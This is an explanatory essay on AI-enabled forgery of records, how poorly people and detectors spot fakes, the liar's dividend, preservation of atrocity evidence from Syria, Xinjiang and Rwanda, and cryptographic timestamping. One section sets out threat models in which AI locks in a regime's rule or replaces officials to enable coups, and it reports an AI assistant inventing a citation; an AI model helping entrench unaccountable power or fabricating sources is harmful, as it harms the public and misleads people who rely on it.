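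Both did worse on the genuine passages. They wrongly called these generated in 9 of 20 judgments, or 45%. One rejected a passage from Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s.

The test produced so few judgments that the true error rate on genuine passages could easily be anywhere between a quarter and two-thirds, and other experts might do much better or worse. Grigorian and Yaghoobian wanted to learn how scholars reason about authenticity, not to measure an error rate. The professors also had only the text to judge by. The country parish passage cites a farming treatise by a "Dr. D'Arblay", and a historian with a library catalogue could have checked whether that book existed.

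### Larger tests on photographs and documents

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kinds of photographs people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each participant judged ten real and ten generated images. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on images from the two best generators, which is no better than guessing. People who took longer over an image did not do better. Four AI models judged the same images and never rejected a real one, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator.

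Small changes to a real document may be harder to spot than a wholly generated fake. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a test in which an OpenAI image model replaced totals, dates or transaction numbers in more than 3,000 documents. People identified the forgeries 50.1% of the time.

Professionals who handle documents every day may not do better if nobody warns them. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit 47 real bank statements, pay slips and tax forms to carry the identities of three invented loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers identified something that had actually been changed in only 14 of their 132 judgments on the forged files. The study comes from a company that sells forgery detection. It included no unaltered files, so it can't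 show how often the reviewers would have doubted real ones.

| Test | Who judged | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorian and Yaghoobian, Victorian prose | 2 professors | 80% | 45% |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence photographs | 136 untrained people | 65% | 36% |
| Tan and colleagues, the same photographs | 4 AI models | 44% | 0% |
| Ren and colleagues, loan documents | 3 loan reviewers | 11% | Not tested |

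Every valid concern that reviewers raised about the loan documents came from numbers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers for the same account. Reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside the file, but only 5 of the 78 where the mismatch appeared only in comparison with another file. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch. Some reviewers complained that a page looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. A forger who keeps linked records consistent therefore removes the clue that worked best. AI can cheaply check thousands of records for consistency.

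Software made to detect AI images also has trouble with documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors, each set at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images. The best one caught 73% of AI-made versions of ordinary photographs but only 59% of AI-made versions of photographed documents. One reason is that a page is mostly blank, so the traces a generator leaves are concentrated around the letters.

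A detector with these error rates would be of little use on a large archive. If 1,000 pages out of a million were forged, the detector would find about 590 of them but would also flag almost 50,000 genuine pages, so only about one flagged page in 85 would be a forgery. According to WITNESS (2025), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, detection tools also lose accuracy on poor-quality footage, though they work well on clear footage of someone talking to the camera. Much of the footage of police violence is of poor quality.

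Training helps a little. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course, and their accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from judging more of the real images to be real, so the analysts had been too suspicious before the course.

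### The liar's dividend

People who know that fakes are common may stop believing true records, which benefits guilty people who call real evidence fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. The tactic does not require AI. In 2017 Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

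A calculation shows why such a claim becomes more plausible as forgery gets cheaper. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a minister took bribes, and a 20% chance that an incriminating video appears if he did. When forging a video was hard, the chance of one appearing about an innocent minister was perhaps 0.2%, so a video made his guilt 100 times as likely as his innocence, or 99% certain. If cheap forgery raises that chance to 10%, the same video makes guilt only twice as likely as innocence, or 67% certain. Five independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise the figure to 97%, but only if one forger could not have made all five.

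Between 2021 and 2022 the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with about 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real politician's offensive remarks or watched a video of them. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. The reply increased support for the politician among people who had only read about the remarks. In the first experiment, opposition to the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. Among people who had seen the video, the reply increased support in only one of four comparisons.

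The benefit of calling a story fake may have little to do with the existence of fakes. The claim won politicians more support than an apology, but not clearly more than a plain denial, which they have always been able to try. There was also some evidence that a fact-check cancelled the gain. The experiments used politicians who had left office and measured opinions right after the politician's reply. At the time, most people had never used an AI image generator.

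In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a stronger effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim but about 3 after the apology.

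However, nobody in this experiment saw the video without a reply. An apology admits the offence, so the gap may exist partly because confessing hurts a politician. People who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, but this belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in scores.

Claiming that a recording was made with AI can also fail in practice. In July 2023, a recording spread online in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others shared controversial views on the country's 2018 revolution. Ardol said that his opponents had made it with AI from public samples of the speakers' voices. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public trusted his tweet even less than a tweet with an actual deepfake, and was more uncertain about it. People's existing opinions of him seem to have influenced their judgment.

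These studies all concern politicians whose critics could answer them. A dictator who controls the press can claim for years that a video is fake and arrest anyone who says otherwise. No experiment has tested how well that works.

### From lost evidence to permanent rule

These abilities suggest an argument that AI could make a regime's rule irreversible:

1. Rulers in the past failed to control records because copies escaped, changing every copy took too much work, and staff kept or leaked the originals.
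2. AI lets a regime discredit the copies that escape by surrounding them with convincing fakes.
3. AI makes the work of changing records cheap.
4. AI replaces most of the staff who might keep or leak something.
5. People need authentic records to end a regime's rule.
6. So nobody can end the rule of a regime that uses AI in this way.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) warns that in the extreme case AI could let authoritarian rulers manufacture "documentation, testimony, and 'public consensus' at will". He also describes *flooding*, in which someone publishes so many plausible fakes that journalists cannot check them all.

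*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could make rule permanent, and that case does not depend on false records. The paper argues that AI as capable as people could keep an institution's goals unchanged for millions of years. Rulers die and their successors change course, but a digital system can store an exact description of its goals in many places and repair any damaged copy. AI systems with those goals could then run the economy and the army. Such a regime would preserve at least some records with extreme care. It would stay in power because nobody could overpower it, whatever people knew about its past.

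| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI can produce convincing old texts and images | Demonstrated by hobbyists and in small tests |
| People and software often miss forged documents | Demonstrated for receipts, bank statements and photographs |
| Calling true evidence fake helps politicians | Demonstrated in experiments for text, mixed results for video |
| A government can rewrite a whole archive without leaving contradictions | Forecast |
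| Fakes can make genuine records useless to a later court | Forecast |
| Losing the evidence makes rule permanent | Forecast, and past cases count against it |

Governments that could forge records on a mass scale may not bother. Anirudh Kanisetti, a historian of medieval India, told Index on Censorship that the Indian right has no incentive yet to doctor original sources, because the public isn't interested in the ambiguities of evidence-based history. If he is right, a popular video that cites no sources can persuade people of a false history.

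### Copies and originals out of reach

Publishing false versions of a record may not be enough to discredit a copy held abroad. Suppose a university in Texas has a scan of a police logbook and the regime publishes fifty false versions. Someone who finds all fifty-one online, with no information about their origin, has little chance of picking the real one. A historian, however, can check the university's records of when it received the scan and from whom. If a library in Berlin has the same version, the regime also has to explain how two foreign institutions came to hold the same forgery. Flooding can therefore confuse casual readers without doing much harm to a court case, provided that the evidence of provenance survives. Cryptographic timestamps can strengthen that evidence.

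Shapiro and Mattmann point out that AI companies now hold copies of a large share of the world's digital text and images, which they collected for training. They propose that the companies keep verified versions of old newspapers and other documents to compare with later forgeries. This would help most with material that was once public, but not with records such as a prison's internal files.

Historians can test a document's paper and ink, a check that AI images cannot pass. In 1983, chemical tests on the Hitler diaries found a whitener in the paper that manufacturers did not use until after the war. Forensic examiners can check identity documents in a similar way. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available image generators and found that they copied the look of identity documents but not the features that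 examiners check. Newer generators will probably make better pictures, but those pictures will still lack physical features such as a watermark in the paper.

This check works only while someone outside the government can examine the originals. A ministry could scan its archive, destroy the paper to save space and later alter the scans. Many records now never exist on paper. So the argument is strongest for records that officials create and keep only on a government server, since there may be no older copy and no original to test.

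### Fewer clerks, but many years

AI probably weakens the check that staff provide. Soviet censorship needed librarians, retouchers and printers, but a dozen engineers could run the newspaper project. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped past attempts to seize power.

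A regime that wants to rule forever has to keep its secrets forever, though. Suppose each person with access to the true records has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year. With 1,000 such people, a leak within the year is almost certain. With 20 people, the chance is only 18% a year, but a leak within fifty years is almost certain, because 20 people over fifty years pose the same total risk as 1,000 people over one. One leaker can also take far more than a clerk with paper files could, since an entire archive may fit on a drive the size of a book.

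The regime could avoid this risk by destroying the true version, but it would then have to govern with its own fakes, and its AI systems would train on invented text. Shapiro and Mattmann cite research finding that models get worse quickly when they train on AI-generated data, so AI developers also have a reason to keep real records apart from fake ones. The regime could still falsify old arrest files, since it doesn't need them to govern.

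The weakest premise in this argument is that people need authentic records to end a regime's rule. Argentina convicted its generals mainly on testimony, and other countries' secret-police files became public only after the rulers had fallen. Forged records could still do serious harm, because once the witnesses to a dictatorship have died, courts and historians have only the records. AI-made records could therefore make impunity for old crimes permanent much more easily than they could keep a government in power forever.

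### Using AI to read surviving archives

Low prices help investigators as well as forgers. At 1,000 tokens a page and the same assumed price, a model could read the University of Texas's copy of 12 million pages from Guatemala's police archive for about $6,000, or somewhat more because the pages are scanned images.

According to Index on Censorship, the Arolsen Archives in Germany already use AI to catalogue documents about people the Nazis persecuted, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, uses it to identify victims whose names were unknown. AI can also decipher old handwriting that few people can still read.

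AI can also help expose forgeries. In the test by Tan and colleagues, people did worst on receipts, judging only 61% correctly, while the best AI model got 90% right. People and models mostly made different mistakes, so using both should catch more fakes than using either alone. A model could also compare millions of documents and list the contradictions between them, such as a signed order that places an officer in one city while the payroll places him in another. The loan reviewers rarely caught such mismatches between files.

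These tools make mistakes that look like findings. When Kanisetti asked Microsoft's Copilot for an essay based on his own research, it cited a paper that did not exist and then misquoted original sources. An archivist can limit the damage by accepting a match only after looking at the scanned page. If the model wrongly flags one page in a thousand, someone has to check 12,000 false matches in the Guatemalan copy, which at two minutes each is about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

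A hostile government can also use a searchable index of perpetrators to find exactly which pages to remove, so it is safer to place a complete copy abroad before anyone starts indexing.

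## Carrying evidence out and keeping it usable in court

People who document crimes cannot always get a copy abroad. From November 1940 the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and about sixty helpers secretly documented life in the Warsaw Ghetto, where the German occupiers had confined the city's Jews. They collected diaries, ration cards, posters and interviews with refugees, including a man who had escaped from the Chełmno death camp. In August 1942, during the deportations to Treblinka, the teacher Israel Lichtenstein and two of his former pupils buried ten metal boxes of papers under a school. The group buried two milk cans of papers there in February 1943 and reportedly hid a third part of the archive elsewhere that April.

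Only three of the helpers who knew about the archive survived the war. One of them, Hersz Wasser, led searchers to the place in the ruins where they dug up the boxes in September 1946. Water had damaged many of the papers. Building workers found the milk cans in December 1950. The two finds contain about 35,000 pages. Only a few charred sheets of the third part have been found.

Burying the papers preserved them but kept them from people who could have used them. The boxes were dug up less than two weeks before the Nuremberg judges announced their verdicts on the Nazi leaders. The group had also sent reports to London through the Polish underground in 1942, and the BBC broadcast some of the news, but the deportations from Warsaw still began that summer.

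### Seven steps

| Step | What someone has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Make or copy the record | The picture shows a wound but no place or date |
| Concealment | Hide it from the police | The only person who knows the hiding place dies |
| Transfer | Take it out of the government's reach | Guards search the courier |
| Authentication | Establish what it is and where it came from | The file has lost its metadata, such as the time a camera recorded |
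| Chain of custody | Log everyone who handles it | Nobody can say who had it for six months |
| Storage | Keep the original safe and readable | A flood, a broken drive or a deleted account |
| Disclosure | Show it to the defence, including parts that help the accused | The source gave it on condition of secrecy |

International judges usually admit evidence fairly freely and decide later how much weight it deserves, so a gap in the log may make a document less persuasive without keeping it out of court.

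Failing to disclose evidence can stop a trial. In 2008, the International Criminal Court (ICC) was about to begin its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, by promising to keep them confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga's defense, but the prosecutor could not show them to him or even to the judges. The judges suspended the case for months, until the sources agreed to let the court see the documents. An investigator who promises a frightened source complete secrecy may therefore get a document that no prosecutor can use.

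### Caesar's photographs

A Syrian military police photographer, known for years only as "Caesar", recorded evidence as part of his job. Before the 2011 uprising he photographed accidents and crime scenes. Afterwards his unit photographed the bodies of people who had died in security service custody. Each body had three numbers, which identified the detainee, the branch that had held him and the doctor's record of the death. The pictures let officials certify deaths without showing families the bodies.

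For about two years, Caesar copied the pictures onto memory sticks and carried them past checkpoints in his clothes. A friend stored the files, and Caesar fled in August 2013. He revealed his name, Farid al-Madhan, only in 2025, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

Lawyers hired by Qatar published the first report on the photographs in January 2014. Qatar supported Assad's opponents, so the report needed independent checks. Assad said a year later that nobody had verified the pictures. The FBI examined a sample and found no sign of manipulation. Human Rights Watch used satellite images to match a courtyard in the pictures to a military hospital in Damascus, and verified the cases of 27 of the dead with their relatives and friends.

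Human Rights Watch also corrected the lawyers' estimate of about 11,000 victims to 6,786. Of the 53,275 images, 28,707 showed dead detainees, and most of the rest showed dead soldiers or the scenes of attacks. Researchers used the numbers on the bodies to group the detainee pictures by person, with an average of about four pictures each. The count is a minimum for the places and years that Caesar's unit covered, not a total for Syria.

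France showed some of the photographs to the UN Security Council in April 2014. A month later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have sent the Syrian war to the ICC. The United States later named a sanctions law after Caesar. Assad stayed in power for almost eleven years after the photographs became public, until a rebel offensive removed him.

### A million pages and a trial in Koblenz

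The photographs showed that detainees had died but not who had given the orders. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), a private group founded by the Canadian investigator William Wiley, went looking for the orders. When rebels captured a police station or intelligence office, CIJA's Syrian staff tried to reach it before anyone burned the files. Couriers drove the papers through checkpoints and over the border, often after hiding them for months. At least one of CIJA's people died doing this work. The group eventually got more than a million pages out of Syria. Staff at its European headquarters scanned and numbered each page, recorded where it came from and locked up the original.

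According to a 2016 article by Ben Taub in *The New Yorker*, the documents included decisions made by a committee of security chiefs in Damascus and reviewed and signed by Assad. Investigators could trace an instruction from the committee to a provincial office, then find that office's report on the arrests it had made. The Chadian police files had contained the same kind of evidence against Hissène Habré.

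CIJA often had to rely on rebels for access to a building, and the rebels had a motive to plant or remove papers. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask what had happened to the files before CIJA arrived. One way to answer is to compare papers from different towns. If an order from Damascus turns up with the same reference number in two offices that different rebel groups captured, a forger would have needed access to both.

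Germany can try crimes against humanity committed anywhere. In April 2020 a court in Koblenz began trying Anwar Raslan, who had run interrogations at an intelligence branch in Damascus, and Eyad al-Gharib, a junior officer. Both had come to Germany as refugees and told officials about their old jobs. The court heard more than 80 witnesses, including many survivors. A forensic pathologist explained the signs of starvation and beating in Caesar's pictures. Caesar's group had given German prosecutors original image files with their metadata in 2017. Caesar did not testify, but a French journalist who had interviewed him did. A CIJA director described how the group had collected its documents.

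The court sentenced al-Gharib to four and a half years in prison in 2021 and Raslan to life in January 2022. Prosecutors had accused Raslan of 58 murders, and the judges found 27 proved. This suggests the judges weighed the evidence for individual deaths rather than treating thousands of photographs as proof of every charge.

### Files on the floor

Assad fled to Russia on 8 December 2024. Over the next few days, families, journalists and looters walked into unguarded prisons and intelligence offices. Officials had burned some of the records. In Saydnaya prison, people searching for missing relatives trampled on registers and took pages away. This is understandable, since a mother might learn from a single line whether her son was alive. But once a page leaves its folder, an investigator may no longer be able to tell which office produced it or which other pages belonged with it.

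Rights groups urged Syria's new authorities to guard the buildings, while volunteers and journalists photographed and collected what they could. A scan made on the spot, with a note of the room and shelf, would help even if the original later disappeared. A reporter who took home a striking document might save it from a fire, but could also give a defence lawyer a reason to challenge it.

In December 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and the German broadcaster NDR revealed a newer set of more than 33,000 photographs from the military police. The photographs show over 10,000 dead detainees, and most date from 2015 to 2024. So the government kept photographing the people it killed long after Caesar's pictures became public, apparently because it thought it needed the records despite the risk of another leak.

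### The Damascus judgments

In August 2026, the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus issued Syria's first judgments against senior figures of the Assad government. Abdulghany (2026), in *A Verdict with No Public Record*, describes the outcomes:

| Date | Defendant | Present at trial | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Atef Najib, former political security chief in Daraa | Yes | Death |
| 11 August | Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and five others | No | Death |
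| 18 August | Wassim al-Assad, a relative of the former president | Yes | Death |
| 24 August | Ahmad Hassoun, former grand mufti | Yes | Life in prison |

The court ruled that a former president has no immunity and that neither amnesties nor the passage of time prevented the trial. Only the men who were present can appeal, not those the court tried *in absentia*.

The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which monitors the trials, also found witnesses for the prosecution and supplied documents from its database, according to its report *Fair-trial shortcomings in Syria's transitional justice process* (2026). It had preserved some of this evidence for more than a decade. The charges against Najib concerned the detention and torture of children and the shooting of protesters in Daraa in 2011, so without old evidence the court would have depended on memories from fifteen years earlier.

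SJAC regards helping prosecutors and monitoring the trials as complementary. The two roles could conflict, because a group that supplies evidence has an interest in seeing that evidence succeed. But two days after the last of the August judgments, SJAC published criticism of how the court handled the cases.

The Damascus court's sentences are public, but as of 19 November it had not published its reasons, so nobody outside the court could tell whether the preserved documents mattered, whether the judges relied mostly on witnesses, or what linked Assad personally to the crimes. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, sees this as the main problem with the trials. The Koblenz judges, by contrast, explained why they found some murders proved and others not.

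The speed of the trials also raises questions. Najib's took three and a half months and Wassim al-Assad's eight weeks, compared with almost 21 months for Raslan's. A quick trial can be fair if the evidence is simple, but only the reasoned judgment could show whether that was the case here. Assad's absence makes the omission worse, because he was not there to dispute documents or question witnesses.

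The death penalty can also keep good evidence out of court. In 2016, after vetoes in the Security Council, the UN General Assembly created a body to collect evidence on Syria for future trials. Its rules allow it to share files only for cases where the defendant does not face execution. A Syrian prosecutor who seeks the death penalty therefore gives up access to one of the largest collections of evidence about the war. Alzoubi (2026), in *Syria*, reports that prosecutors have charged several dozen people since Assad's fall, some of them for crimes committed under the new authorities.

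### Making a video usable

Syrians also posted huge numbers of videos online. A court will want to know who downloaded a video, when and from where. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published guidance on this in the 2020 *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. It gives investigators and judges a common standard, though it does not bind courts.

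Suppose a video appears to show soldiers shooting prisoners beside a mosque. Under the protocol, an investigator would first save these items:

- the web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page
- the video file and any metadata inside it
- the comments and other surrounding material
- a note of who saved it, when and on which computer
- a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters it.

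An investigator locks away one copy of the video and works on another to check whether it shows what the caption claims. A search for earlier versions may reveal that someone posted it years ago about a different war. She can find the location by comparing a minaret and street in the video with satellite images, and use shadows to estimate the time. If a three-metre pole casts a three-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At any place on a given date, that happens at most once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which it is.

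These checks can establish the place and narrow down the time, but they rarely establish who gave the order. In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli over the killing of 33 people, relying heavily on videos from social media. Some appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot, which made it much easier than usual to link him to the killings. Gunmen killed him in 2021 before he could stand trial, so no judges heard a defence challenge to the videos.

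### When platforms delete the evidence

Videos of atrocities often break the rules of the websites that host them. In 2017 YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos, and it removed many videos that Syrians had posted to document attacks. The software could recognize a beheading or a militant's flag but couldn't determine why someone had uploaded the video.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media posts, videos and pictures cited in its reports and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. The Syrian Archive, a group that saves such material, found that about a fifth of its 1.7 million YouTube videos were no longer online. Both figures cover only material that someone had noticed before it disappeared. Platforms' software can now remove a video before anybody sees it, and outsiders can't count those removals. The platforms did not cause every loss, because some users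 delete their own posts out of fear.

The companies have good reasons to remove these videos, which can recruit killers and humiliate the dead. But they could hide a video from the public and still keep a copy for investigators. globalgovernance.eu's *Silencing Dissent* (2025) calls for global norms requiring platforms to safeguard possible evidence of abuses and disclose what they remove.

Even when a company keeps a copy, investigators may not get it. In 2018, Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's army for spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority. The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court to make Facebook hand over the deleted posts. A judge agreed in September 2021, reasoning that a privacy law did not protect material the company had taken down. A more senior judge reversed most of that order in December. The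 law was meant to stop companies from handing over people's messages, and it has no general exception for foreign genocide cases.

### Leaked and hacked files

Caesar had official access to his photographs, but the Xinjiang Police Files came from an anonymous hacker. The hacker obtained thousands of photographs and internal documents from police computers in two counties of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and gave them to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher. A group of news organizations published them in May 2022. The files included pictures of more than 2,800 detainees, instructions to shoot people who tried to escape, and speeches by senior officials.

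Zenz and the reporters could not question the hacker in public, so they checked the files themselves. Some photographs had location data that matched police stations or detention centres. Reporters phoned officials whose names and numbers appeared in the documents, and found relatives abroad who recognized people in the pictures. China's foreign ministry called the files a smear but did not show that any particular document was false.

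These checks make it very unlikely that someone invented the whole collection, but a hacker could still slip one forged order into thousands of real files. A court would need to separately check any document that a conviction depended on.

Theft alone does not usually make evidence inadmissible in international courts. The ICC's founding treaty excludes evidence obtained by violating human rights only if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability, or if using it would seriously damage the integrity of the trial. A prosecutor who paid someone to break into a computer would struggle to pass the second test. A prosecutor who received the stolen files from a stranger would have a better chance, though the break-in still invaded the privacy of the people in the photographs. Judges at the Yugoslav tribunal admitted phone intercepts that the defence said the Bosnian authorities had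 made illegally.

Authenticity can be a bigger obstacle. In 2015 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks because the defence had not shown they were genuine. Being well known or publicly available does not establish where a document came from.

The Xinjiang files reached the public, but no international court has had to rule on them. China has not joined the ICC, and the court's prosecutor declined to investigate in 2020. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

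### The Rwanda tribunal's archives

Someone has to keep the evidence after the trials end. The UN's tribunal for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda closed in 2015, and its tribunal for the former Yugoslavia closed in 2017. A smaller body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, took over their remaining work. It keeps the archives, protects witnesses and sends evidence to national prosecutors, so it has to decide what those prosecutors may see without exposing a witness.

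In June 2026 the Security Council debated where the archives should go. Rwanda's justice minister, Emmanuel Ugirashebuja, asked for the Rwandan files. He argued that for survivors, moving them to Rwanda would mean "the return of an essential part of their history" (UN News, *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears*, 2026). The claim has some force because the crimes happened in Rwanda, most survivors live there and few can afford to visit an archive abroad. Rwanda also has experience, since it keeps the records of the community courts that handled almost two million genocide cases.

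Tanzania, which hosted the tribunal in Arusha, replied that the files were already in a neutral place with modern facilities and broad access. A government that holds the originals can decide who sees them, and Rwanda's government has a stake in what they contain. The tribunal's prosecutors also investigated killings in 1994 by the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that ended the genocide and has ruled the country since, but they never charged any of its members. Carla Del Ponte, a former chief prosecutor, has said that she was removed from the Rwandan cases in 2003 because she pursued that investigation. The confidential files also identify protected witnesses, including some who testified for the defence and might fear the government.

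Countries of the former Yugoslavia have a similar dispute. UN News reports that Serbia offered to preserve relevant material, while Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina stressed the need for access and worried that political commitment to transparency might be lacking.

The Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, proposed transferring management of the archives to the UN Secretariat, according to IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*. This would not by itself determine where the archives should be kept. Under the Mechanism's statute, they belong to the UN wherever they are, but legal ownership would not stop a host government from sending police into the building.

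The Council apparently still had not decided by early December 2026. Russia had long wanted a deadline for transferring the Mechanism's work, and its objections blocked a joint statement in the spring. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, found that members were still negotiating on 1 July, a day after the chief prosecutor's term ended. Latif (2026), in *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* ("The end of The Hague, freedom for Mladić?"), reported that most other members rejected a fixed closing date, partly because of the archives.

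Russia's foreign ministry then declared that the Mechanism had ceased to exist because the Council had not adopted a resolution, Sputnik Serbia reported. Nine Council members rejected this claim in August, according to the Cyprus News Agency. Their argument is stronger, because the resolution that created the Mechanism lets it continue for further two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise", as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. It therefore needs no new decision to continue. In October the General Assembly was still debating the Mechanism's work, and India urged the Mechanism to keep preserving the archives, according to IANS's *India backs UN mechanism set up to continue work of tribunals* (2026).

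Digital copies could satisfy much of Rwanda's claim. The UN could give Rwanda a full set of the public records and keep the originals and confidential files elsewhere. But the Mechanism still has to digitize and preserve much of the material. In February, the UN's internal auditors told it to give priority to the records that national investigators and prosecutors need.

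## Timestamps and tamper-evident archives

If the UN gives Rwanda a digital copy of the genocide tribunal's records, the two sets may later differ, and someone will have to find out which one has changed. An examiner can test the ink and paper of an old page, but an altered digital file may show no sign of alteration. A chain-of-custody log helps only if judges trust the people who kept it. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to make digital archives *tamper-evident*, so that outsiders can detect later changes even if they can't prevent them.

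### Hashes and signatures

The hash an investigator records for a saved video comes from a *hash function*, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The formula is quick to compute, but it should be practically impossible to find a *collision*, two different files with the same hash. Finding one for SHA-256 by trying files at random would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

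A hash doesn't reveal the file, so someone can publish the hash of a secret document now and produce the document years later. This is risky for very short records. If the file contains only a detainee's name, the police can hash every name in the population register and see which one matches.

A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a hash. The signer has a private key, which he keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check his signatures. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the keys come from two prime numbers. If the primes are 2 and 11, the signer can publish their product, 22, and the number 3, and keep the number 7 secret. To sign the hash value 5, he computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 22 and gives the remainder, 3, as his signature. Anyone can check it by raising the signature to the published power, 3, which gives 27, and dividing by 22, which leaves a remainder of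 5, the hash value.

The secret 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (2 − 1) × (11 − 1). Someone who can factor 22, or split it into the primes 2 and 11, can therefore work out the 7 and forge signatures. Real keys today usually use the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, which is extremely hard to factor.

### A chain in other people's hands

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a simple service that keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send. Such a service could read the documents, run out of space or lose them. The paper solves these problems by having clients send only a hash, to which the service adds the time and its signature, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

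Their main solution was to link the certificates:

certificate *n* = (*n*, time, client, document's hash, link *n*)

link *n* = (time, client and hash from certificate *n* − 1, hash of link *n* − 1)

To backdate a document, the timestamping service would have to fit it into certificates that other clients already hold. A sceptic can check by asking the next client for her certificate, then the client after her, for as long as he likes. The service could therefore cheat only by preparing a fake chain of certificates longer than anyone would check.

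Haber and Stornetta's second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which *k* other users must sign it, so a forger can't choose the signers. If a share *ε* of the users would help him cheat, he has to try about (1/*ε*)^*k* versions of the document before the hash selects only accomplices. Even if 90% of users are dishonest, he would need roughly 10²³ tries when 500 signatures are required. But if the same police force can coerce all the users, *ε* may be 1, and he would succeed on the first try.

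Haber and Stornetta also saw the value of stamping records before anyone knows which ones will matter. The mechanic died nine days after his arrest, and a police station that stamped its log every evening could not have quietly changed the entry about him after his death. Haber and Stornetta suggested stamping one daily list of hashes instead of each document, which also lets an inspector see whether anyone has destroyed a document on the list.

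*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed printing a hash in a newspaper every day, because libraries keep newspapers on microfilm. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company does this weekly in *The New York Times*, and a customer can check a document against the printed hash without the company's help. NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* reports that, according to one of the inventors, the hash depends on every request the company has received since 1995. Soviet censors could not check the libraries in their own country, and a forger would have to replace the same newspaper page in libraries around the world.

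### Eight records and one number

An archive may have millions of records but room for only one hash in a newspaper. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes of all the records into one. The archive hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the *root*, is left.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how this works. To combine two values, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add them, and keep the last two digits. Eight pages of an arrest log have the hashes in the first row, and someone then alters page 3:

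| Level | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pages | 12, 85, 40, 63, 27, 91, 08, 54 | 12, 85, **77**, 63, 27, 91, 08, 54 |
| Four pairs | 31, 61, 18, 02 | 31, **72**, 18, 02 |
| Two halves | 20, 68 | **97**, 68 |
| Root | 36 | **67** |

Anyone who wrote down the 36 can tell that the log has changed. A forger could easily find a false page that still gives 36, because there are only 100 possible values, but he could not do this with SHA-256.

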